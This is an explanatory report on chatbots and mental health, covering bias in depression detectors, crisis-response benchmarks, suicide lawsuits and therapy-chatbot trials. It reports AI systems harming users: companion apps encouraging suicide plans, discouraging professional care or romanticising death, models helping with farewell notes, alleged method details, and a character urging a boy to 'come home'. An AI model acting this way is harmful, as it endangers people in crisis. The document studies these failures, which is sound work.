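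The models may have been trained on too few men's voices. The researchers also suggest that some men hold back emotion when they speak, which would leave fewer signs of depression in their voices. The models missed some depressed people who spoke in a neutral or monotone way, even though flat speech is a recognised sign of depression.

The difference between the sexes was less consistent on another task, counting from one to ten. One model detected 87% of the depressed men and 75% of the depressed women. Otani and colleagues suggest that counting may suit men better because it makes fewer emotional demands. But with about 15 depressed people of each sex, one or two can change the result considerably, and the researchers call the comparison underpowered.

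Research on written emotion makes it more plausible that men's distress is harder to detect. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) compared word lists, standard machine learning and language models, and found that all three missed emotions more often in men's writing. This happened even though neither the models nor the people who labeled the texts had information about who wrote them. But the study was about emotions, and a depressed man may not write about his emotions at all.

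### Race, language and culture

People with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and many text detectors use this as a sign of depression. Rai, Stade and colleagues (*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, 2024) tested whether this pattern holds for both Black and White Americans. They collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores from 868 people, half Black and half White, with the two groups matched by age and sex. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with depression severity. Words about worthlessness, self-criticism and being an outsider were also linked to depression only in the White group.

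The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on White participants accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores among White people and less than 2% among Black people, based on squared correlations. It would be of little use for deciding which Black users need help.

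The model trained on Black participants' posts did no better for them than the other model, which suggests that a lack of Black people in the training data isn't the only problem. Rai told Penn Today that a model might need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's posts, or that Black people might not show signs of depression on social media because of perceived stigma. According to the paper, the signs could also be in features the team did not examine, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. Training on more posts would help only if the posts contain these signs.

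The same pronouns are also poor signs of depression in some other languages. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (2023) found that they were not important for detecting depression on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where depressed users often leave out the subject of a sentence. Korean speakers often drop "I" too. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025) found no significant link between these pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean patients, but all of them had bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the link.

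A developer who translates an English word list into Korean could therefore build a detector that looks for a word people seldom say. Most research would not reveal this problem. Of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, 76% used English text, and only 5.5% reported participants' race, ethnicity or cultural background.

### Attempts to even out the errors

Developers can reduce these differences, but sometimes with serious drawbacks. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested several remedies on the DAIC-WOZ transcripts. They started with Mental-RoBERTa, a language model trained on writing about mental health, and measured its sensitivity in each group. They then changed the training so that it always prioritized reducing errors in whichever group the model did worst on. When comparing men and women, they also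 balanced the number of each in the training data.

| Group | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 39% | 73% |
| Women | 53% | 82% |
| White | 71% | 63% |
| African American | 46% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 0% | 88% |

The apparent large improvement for Hispanic participants is based on only three people with depression, and only 24% of the Hispanic participants whom the corrected model flagged had depression. The corrected model also missed more depressed White participants than before.

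Another method penalised the model for any gap between groups. It raised sensitivity to at least 98% for all three racial groups, nearly eliminating the differences between them. But it did so by flagging almost everyone, including about 85% of the people who weren't depressed. The result was close to perfect by the researchers' measure of fairness, which compared only sensitivity. A fairness score therefore needs to be read alongside the number of false alarms.

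Junias and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini. With one labeled interview as an example, it found 74% of the depressed men and 81% of the depressed women. Adding a list of language patterns linked to depression raised those figures to 80% and 85%. Also telling the model to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally narrowed the gap slightly, but the figures fell to 78% and 81%. Neither this instruction nor extra examples consistently reduced the racial differences. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate for African American participants than for White ones. This may be because people say things in an interview that they wouldn't post on Facebook, but with only nine depressed African Americans in the data, it may also be chance.

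Watawana and colleagues recommend removing the interviewer's words, which is the simplest remedy for interviewer shortcuts. This stops a model from relying on Ellie's questions about therapy, but it can't make the participants' words more informative. Longformer scored 0.68 on the DAIC-WOZ test set without Ellie's words.

Junias and colleagues tested their remedies only on DAIC-WOZ, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other datasets or to people who don't speak English. Otani and colleagues tested their voice models on a separate group of patients, recruited at a different institution, but deliberately did not correct for the shortage of men. Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 studies and found none with rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting.

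A proper test would need far more people from each group. To measure a sensitivity of about 70% to within ten percentage points either way, researchers need roughly 80 people with depression. If one person in ten is depressed, they would have to give diagnostic interviews to about 800 people from every group they want to compare.

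## Do chatbots recognise a suicidal crisis and act on it?

In tests, general chatbots now recognise most suicidal crises, but they often leave out some of the help clinicians want the person to get. Companion apps recognise fewer crises and seldom refer users to human help. The most detailed evidence comes from two tests released in October 2026. In one, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, graded 25 models against criteria that clinicians had tailored to each conversation. In the other, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, and the research organisation FAR.AI tested products the public uses, including two companion apps.

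### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 718 English conversations. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, which cover suicidal thoughts and plans, self-injury, psychosis, grief and other kinds of distress. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in almost all the others.

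Each conversation has its own list of criteria, usually about ten, each weighted from 1 to 20 by how much it matters in that situation. A language model drafted most of the lists from a clinician's notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. Three LLM judges decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion. In conversations with three user messages, they grade only the chatbot's last reply.

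A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose a user writes that everything feels heavy and asks what the point of trying is. The chatbot replies warmly, asks whether the user is thinking of suicide, and suggests talking to a friend. In the table below, the criteria about emotional pain and the crisis line, and their weights, come from an example in the paper. The other rows are invented.

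| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises possible suicidal thoughts | 16 | Yes | 16 |
| Acknowledges the pain without agreeing that things are hopeless | 12 | Yes | 12 |
| Gives the number of 988, the US crisis line | 18 | No | 0 |
| Suggests something the user can do now to feel calmer | 14 | No | 0 |
| Makes no harmful suggestion | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Doesn't lecture or shame the user | 8 | Yes | 8 |
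| Explains that it isn't a clinician | 4 | No | 0 |
| Total | 82 | | 46 |

The reply scores 46 out of 82, or 56%. With the crisis line's number it would have scored 64 out of 82, or 78%.

A model's overall score is its average across all 718 conversations, each run three times. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored lowest, at 41.2%, mostly because it often failed to recognise that the user was in crisis. Reference replies prepared by the clinicians scored 98.7%. The clinicians could see the criteria while they worked, so their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria but doesn't measure how well a clinician would do without them.

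Perfect replies were rare. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, but the median model did so in only 2.3%.

### The gap between recognition and action

The models did best on criteria about what to avoid, and worst on several that required them to do something.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not lecturing or shaming | 98.2% | 99.2% |
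| Not making harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Steps to calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explaining that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

A developer who checked only for harmful replies would therefore see a nearly perfect record.

Rein and colleagues also counted how often a model recognised a crisis but didn't follow through. They found that the models met every recognition criterion in about 68 of every 100 conversations. In 44 of those 68, the models also took every specified step towards help, and in the other 24 they missed at least one. The paper's central finding is that models missed a step in 35.3% of the conversations in which they had fully recognised the crisis. Even Muse Spark 1.2 missed a step in 15.9% of such conversations.

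A model that missed a step may still have directed the user to help. The invented reply above, for example, would count as a miss because it suggested a friend but not the crisis line. To see how serious the misses were, the researchers examined a random sample of 200. In 94.5% of them, the model had at some point encouraged the user to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone they trusted, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 8%, it had never suggested a source of human help that was adequate to the danger.

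When a model recognised the crisis, it failed to make any referral in about 2% of conversations. More often, its advice was too general, or it left out a specific service or safety step.

The scoring rule also makes some replies look worse than they were. In about a fifth of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model suggested human help earlier but didn't repeat the suggestion in its last reply. Rein and colleagues count this as a failure because the last reply is the one the user is left with, but a person who received a crisis number two messages ago can scroll up and find it.

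More worryingly, replies did not become more complete as the danger grew. The average score was 70.5% when the user was thinking about suicide or self-harm, 70.0% when they were planning it and 71.9% when they were acting on it. Non-suicidal self-injury had the lowest average of any topic, at 62.8%.

Claude Fable 5 returned a blank message instead of a reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% with users whose agitation was escalating, but only 0.8% with users planning suicide. The researchers traced the blanks to a content filter but couldn't tell whether it was run by Anthropic or by the service they used to reach the model, so people who use the Claude app may never encounter it. The newer Fable 5.1 returned blank messages in 1.7% of attempts.

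### Models often prefer the reply without the missing step

A model might leave out a crisis line because it fails to detect when one is needed, or because it rates the reply as better without one. To separate these explanations, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own failed replies next to replies that met the missed criterion. They first asked which reply was better without mentioning the criterion, then revealed it and asked which reply met it.

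The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion, but they hadn't chosen it as the better message. This pattern accounted for 85% of the criterion weight they lost, while criteria that a model couldn't apply even after reading them accounted for only 4%. When the missing item was a source of help, the models explicitly defended leaving it out 39.4% of the time.

The models may sometimes be right to prefer the less complete reply. A woman who has just said she already sees a therapist every week might find another list of phone numbers dismissive. The researchers don't say whose judgement is better, since that is a clinical question. Style also affected the models' choices. They picked the more complete reply 10.4% of the time when it was the clinicians' reference reply, but 34% of the time when another model had written it.

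If the omissions are mostly a matter of preference, developers should be able to reduce them with clearer instructions or training. But in a smaller test, when the researchers gave a model its own explanation of what its reply lacked and asked for a new reply, the new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

### Scale AI's tie to Meta

Meta bought about 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places in Scale AI's test. Rein and colleagues identify those models as Meta's but do not mention the stake.

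One of the three judges was also a Meta model and was the most lenient, so the researchers checked whether the judges had favoured Meta's models. Without that judge, Muse Spark 1.2's score fell from 88.4% to 81.5%, but it stayed in first place. Models from companies with no judge on the panel lost slightly more. A completely different panel, with no Meta model, ranked the same five models at the top in the same order. Favouritism by the judges is therefore unlikely to explain Muse Spark's lead. These checks can't show whether Meta had trained its models on similar conversations or towards similar criteria.

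Reply length is a better reason to doubt the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, compared with a median of 320 for all the models, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After adjusting for length, Muse Spark 1.2 dropped to seventh. That adjustment is probably too large, since a safety plan takes up space. The gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it hardly changed with length, so that finding doesn't depend on which model ranks first.

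### Companion apps compared with general chatbots

DistressBench covers models that developers can build into products, but companion apps add their own characters and instructions. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested finished products through their public interfaces. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, consists of 960 conversations of 20 turns each, recorded between May and July 2026.

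A language model simulated six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each in one version with passive suicidal ideation and another with an explicit plan. GPT-5.4 then checked every turn for nine harmful behaviours, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging professional care, and seven protective ones. The researchers tested Character.AI with three characters because its users choose which character they talk to.

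| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The Character.AI character presented as a therapist did worst, so leaving out the bully, an obviously hostile choice, would not improve the platform's results. General chatbots can also be unsafe. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but behaved harmfully about as often as the companion apps. It sometimes gave a crisis line while also affirming the wish to disappear.

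The difference in referrals was even larger. When the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps referred them to crisis or mental health services in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. Yet the companion apps responded sympathetically about 60% as often as the general chatbots, so a user could easily feel understood without learning of anyone to call.

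### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

A suicide plan makes the danger more urgent. When users had one, the general chatbots referred them more often, in 96.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.5 behaved harmfully less often. The companion apps also referred users more often, but still in only 17.9% of conversations, and their harmful behaviours rose from an average of about 11 per conversation to 19.

Some of that increase came from apps actively encouraging suicide. In 170 of the 240 companion conversations about a plan, the app presented suicide as normal or attractive, supported the plan, or supplied harmful information. The most common problem was discouraging professional care or claiming to replace it, which the apps did 5.77 times per conversation on average, up from 2.02. Only four of the researchers' six outside experts agreed with the definition of this problem, making it one of the two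 most disputed, and the team then revised the definitions.

The widow had the worst results of the six. When she had a suicide plan, the companion apps averaged 29.2 harmful behaviours per conversation with her, and the general chatbots averaged 7.7, also their highest. In one conversation she told Replika that she was about to act, and it replied as though she were going to bed. The researchers found that apps were especially likely to romanticise death with her or present themselves as a substitute for other people. This fits the earlier concern about tender replies to bereaved users in danger.

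Recognition also seemed to get worse when the conversation was about a suicide plan. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the crisis in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. Part of this fall may come from the scoring. A conversation doesn't count as fully recognised if the chatbot misses even one message about a plan, and conversations about a plan contain many more such messages. The same rule may help explain why Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 100% to 76.7%.

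### Other crisis tests

Several other teams have run similar tests. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) developed one, *VERA-MH*, at the mental health company Spring Health, and Vowels and colleagues compared far more models in K-Bench. In 2025, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots. Scienceline (2026) describes a study of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary by the maker of another app, gives the results of that study. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* covers a study in JAMA Network Open in which researchers posed as teenagers in a health crisis.

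The 2025 results are now history, because developers have since replaced or updated many of the models.

| Test | Date | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | May 2026 | 100 simulated users at different levels of suicide risk, in conversations of up to 30 turns | Of ten models in one application of the test, none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care |
| K-Bench | September 2026 | 200 simulated patients and 125 setups of 33 models, in conversations of up to 20 turns | The leading models scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk, and the weakest scored 52 |
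| RAND questions | August 2025 (history) | 30 single questions, each put 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | None directly answered the highest-risk questions, but replies to intermediate ones were inconsistent |
| 29 chatbots | August 2025 (history) | Researchers sent suicidal messages and rated each chatbot adequate, marginal or inadequate | None met the full standard |
| Simulated teenagers | October 2025 (history) | 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, 15 of them companion apps | 46.7% of replies were rated appropriate and 62.7% empathetic |

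K-Bench and VERA-MH seem to contradict each other, possibly because they give different weight to the end of the conversation. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning or referral. They left those items out of the score instead of counting them as failures. A model could therefore score very well on K-Bench without completing the steps that models most often missed in DistressBench. Rein and colleagues cite the ten-model result and note that it matches what they found, which was good detection followed by weak guidance.

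K-Bench is more informative about an earlier step, whether models ask the user about the danger. On average, the models scored 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, and the weakest scored 22.1. Instructions to act therapeutically didn't reliably help. They raised the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37, with the largest gains among weak models. Such instructions greatly improved the older models that Moore and colleagues tested, so they may help the best current models less.

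Models have become better at handling obvious crises. In August 2026, the San Francisco nonprofit Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models released since May 2024. The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models such as GPT-4o. But they still helped with some dangerous requests that looked like practical tasks, such as writing a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that models increasingly give helpful and harmful responses in the same reply. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note.

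Subtle signs also remain difficult for chatbots. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company mpathic in which six models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. The test used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. In DistressBench, the user states the distress explicitly in 77% of conversations, so its scores may overstate how well models recognise distress in people who only hint at it.

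### How realistic are the users?

In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed whatever the chatbot says, so the user may not answer even a good question. Fixed messages make comparisons between models fair, but they can't show whether a reply would have calmed someone down or led them to disclose more. The researchers tested 18 of the conversations with four models and judged at least 90% of the transitions between messages plausible.

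Simulated users can respond to the chatbot, but they may behave unrealistically. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several neat paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues instructed them to write more like real people and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many then left in apparent frustration. The researchers also warn that a language model may portray a suicidal person stereotypically, which is partly why they left race out of the user descriptions.

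Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients' messages with those of real people in 50 conversations with a mental health chatbot, and found considerable overlap. The original studies had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison provides no direct evidence that the simulated suicidal patients were realistic. Transluce tried to narrow this gap with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

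Another objection is that most tests access the models through developer interfaces, while the public uses apps with extra safeguards. Transluce compared the two and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that pointed to help. MIRROR-Eval tested the apps themselves, but its simulated users were set in Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, the local variety of English, which some products may handle less well.

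### How far to trust the LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade a reply wrongly, so its verdicts need checking against clinicians'. In DistressBench, three clinicians separately graded replies to a sample of 75 conversations. Any two of them gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so the researchers also calculated kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

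Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 between the clinicians. They agreed 83.4% of the time, and the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 53.9%. The LLM panel's kappa with the individual clinicians was higher, at 0.73.

That is good evidence that the judges are reliable, at least for deciding whether a reply meets a written criterion. It doesn't show that they are better clinicians, since a majority vote of three smooths out individual slips, while each clinician's verdict was counted individually. The other teams got similar results. In VERA-MH, agreement beyond chance was 0.77 among clinicians and at least as high between clinicians and the LLM judges. In K-Bench, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items.

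MIRROR-Eval's six experts mostly agreed that its definitions of risk and behaviour made sense, but they did not check whether GPT-5.4, the only judge, had applied those definitions correctly to the conversations. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safest products in the results.

This kind of turn-by-turn labelling appears to be hard. Rein and colleagues asked their clinicians to rate individual replies within a conversation as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, but withdrew the ratings because agreement was close to chance (kappa about 0.03). The definitions in MIRROR-Eval are more specific, which should make them easier to apply, but without human labels nobody can tell how much easier.

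The exact counts in MIRROR-Eval therefore deserve caution, especially small differences between products. Judging errors are less likely to explain the broad difference between most general chatbots and the companion apps, because a judge would have to be wrong very often to turn equal performance into 5.4% and 82.9%. Whether a chatbot gave someone a crisis line is also one of the easier things to judge, and the clinicians in DistressBench agreed on 89.5% of the criteria about sources of help.

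### Does a higher score mean better help?

A reply that meets more criteria isn't necessarily better for the person reading it. Someone in acute distress may not finish a 747-word reply, and may miss the phone number in it. Nearly every list of criteria in DistressBench also includes one for explaining that the chatbot isn't a clinician, because the model that drafted the lists was told to include it. Clinicians gave this criterion little weight, but replies still earn credit for a disclaimer that may not help someone in danger.

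The evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall opinion is weak. Clinicians also said whether they would send each reply. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and the ones they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The difference is in the right direction, but the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies they would send.

This problem is worse in tests that reward a chatbot just for refusing, because a refusal can feel like a rejection. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a refusal may also discourage people from seeking further help. Checking replies against a list of things a good reply should do is clearly better than counting refusals, but its value still depends on whether those things help. None of these tests could measure what users did next, because the users weren't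 real.

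## What harm has been documented in real use?

Several people have died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot for months, and court papers and news reports describe some of their conversations in detail. These cases show how a chatbot could contribute to a death, but nobody has measured how often that happens. In a controlled trial, a supervised therapy chatbot did relieve depression, but the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal.

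### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the two groups of users.

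NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the 2025 estimate of suicidal planning. That estimate comes to 1.35 million people a week when applied to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI cites.

To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote definitions of worrying conversations, reviewed them with outside clinicians and looked for matches in ChatGPT's traffic. The company called this an initial analysis and warned that small changes in method could shift the result considerably. Because the conversations are so rare, false alarms could have inflated the estimate. Suppose 1,000 of every million users write about planning suicide, and the detector finds 800 of them. If it wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 700 people. The estimate would then be 0.15% of users, when the true share is 0.10%.

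OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it published no error rates with the estimate. The true figure could also be higher, since the 0.15% covers only explicit signs and would miss someone who hints. Because the figure is weekly, the number of people affected over a year must be larger, but nobody outside the company can tell how much larger without knowing how many people are counted in more than one week.

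The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of American adults reported having seriously considered suicide in 2023, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Some of them open ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. OpenAI counted what people wrote, but did not report how they had felt before they started using ChatGPT, or whether they later called a crisis line, recovered or attempted suicide.

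### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop, in which it had been acting as a therapist called Harry.

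ChatGPT did recommend the 988 crisis line, according to NPR, but it's unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. In a New York Times essay in August 2025, Reiley wrote that Harry had not killed her daughter but had catered to her impulse to hide the worst. She also reported that ChatGPT had helped revise her daughter's farewell note. Transluce found that some recent models still accept this kind of request.

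Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, so OpenAI has not responded to the details in court. A spokesperson told NPR that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones, refuse harmful requests, and direct people to someone they trust, a professional or a local crisis service.

Talking to Harry may have relieved Rottenberg just enough that she kept hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. But people hid such thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and without ChatGPT she might have told nobody. The transcript can't show which is true, because it doesn't record what she would have done otherwise.

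### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died in April 2025. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the lawsuit his parents filed that August, he told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and asked about methods. His parents allege that it answered him in detail and offered crisis resources only some of the time. They also allege that after he survived an attempt in March, it advised him on hiding the marks.

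According to counts in the complaint, he mentioned suicide 213 times in his chats and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's own systems reportedly flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, but his parents allege that the software neither ended the conversations nor started any emergency procedure. If the count and the allegation are right, the main failure was in responding to signs of danger rather than detecting them.

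In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. It also argued that he had misused the product. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's account against them.

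The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, or even in the same reply. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But they don't mean ChatGPT made no difference, since someone already at risk may be the most easily harmed by a bad answer.

### Sewell Setzer

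Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company.

Her complaint describes a romantic and sexual relationship with the character, during which he withdrew from the rest of his life. When he spoke openly of suicide, the character at one point told him not to talk that way. In their last exchange, he wrote that he would come home to it, and it urged him to. The character may simply have been continuing the romance, without connecting the word "home" to what he had written earlier about dying.

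Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the speech at issue in the suit and that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to ideas. The judge rejected the free-speech argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the app caused her son's death. By then, Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18.

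### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

The Raine case has not reached trial. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI in a single proceeding and paused all the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported coordination, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

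The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it remembers intimate details, seems human, is sycophantic and prolongs conversations. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The distinction matters because a family suing over a defective product must prove that the defect contributed to the death, but not that the company was careless. A federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product in the Setzer case, but that ruling doesn't bind California judges.

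One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT's talk of Greek philosophy had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. No court has tested these allegations. The conversations took place months after OpenAI announced that it had greatly reduced unsafe replies, so if the family is right, the problem continued after the models of early 2025.

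States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on 14 October. The main accusation is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, including by assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. A state can generally win a false advertising case without proving that the product caused a particular death, so even if all nine states won, the verdicts might provide little evidence of how often ChatGPT harms anyone.

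### Would these people have died anyway?

The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide every year, or more than 1,500 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it shortly before their deaths, so a death that follows a conversation with ChatGPT is not enough to show that the conversation contributed.

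The same arithmetic is a reason not to dismiss the danger. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. A change that size would be far too small to notice in the overall suicide statistics, and we can't tell from 33 lawsuits whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk.

Individual cases can show how the harm might come about. If a chatbot supplies dangerous information, or urges a boy to come home to it, a reader can see what a safer reply would have been. That makes the transcripts useful to developers even when the cause of death is in dispute. But the cases are very unrepresentative, because they become public only if somebody finds the conversation and the family decides to sue or speak out. Court records also leave out people whose chatbots talked them out of suicide.

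Some people do report being helped. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom (3%) said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. As with the lawsuits, nobody knows what those students would have done without Replika. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, and it probably missed people who disliked the app and stopped using it.

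### Trials of chatbots for depression

A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the chatbot, so that researchers can estimate what would have happened without it. The best-known one tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on conversations written for the purpose. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The table shows how far the average PHQ-9 score fell among participants with depression.

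| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| After 8 weeks | 7.9 points | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |

This is a substantial benefit on a 27-point scale. But the people on the waiting list also improved, more than two-fifths as much as the Therabot group in the first four weeks, although they had received nothing. Looking only at Therabot's users would therefore overstate the chatbot's effect. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because the Therabot group knew they were getting a new treatment and spent more than six hours with it on average, so part of their gain could have come from hope or attention. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist or with ChatGPT.

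Heinz and colleagues supervised Therabot much more closely than chatbots are supervised in ordinary use. They excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Staff read the conversations after the messages had been sent, and intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and another 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it had given medical advice. Suicidal thoughts can therefore emerge even among people screened for them. The results also come from a chatbot monitored by staff, unlike Rottenberg's.

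A trial of this size also can't rule out rare harms. If none of 106 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 30,000 people among a million similar users.

Larger trials of general chatbots have been less encouraging, though they did not select people with depression. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for about 20 minutes. Some discussed a personal matter such as their health or a relationship, while a control group discussed hobbies. Three-quarters of those who got advice later reported following it, but after two to three weeks the advice group's well-being was no better than the control group's. One short conversation is a weak treatment, so this result doesn't contradict the Therabot trial. It does suggest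 that users following a chatbot's advice is poor evidence that the advice helps.

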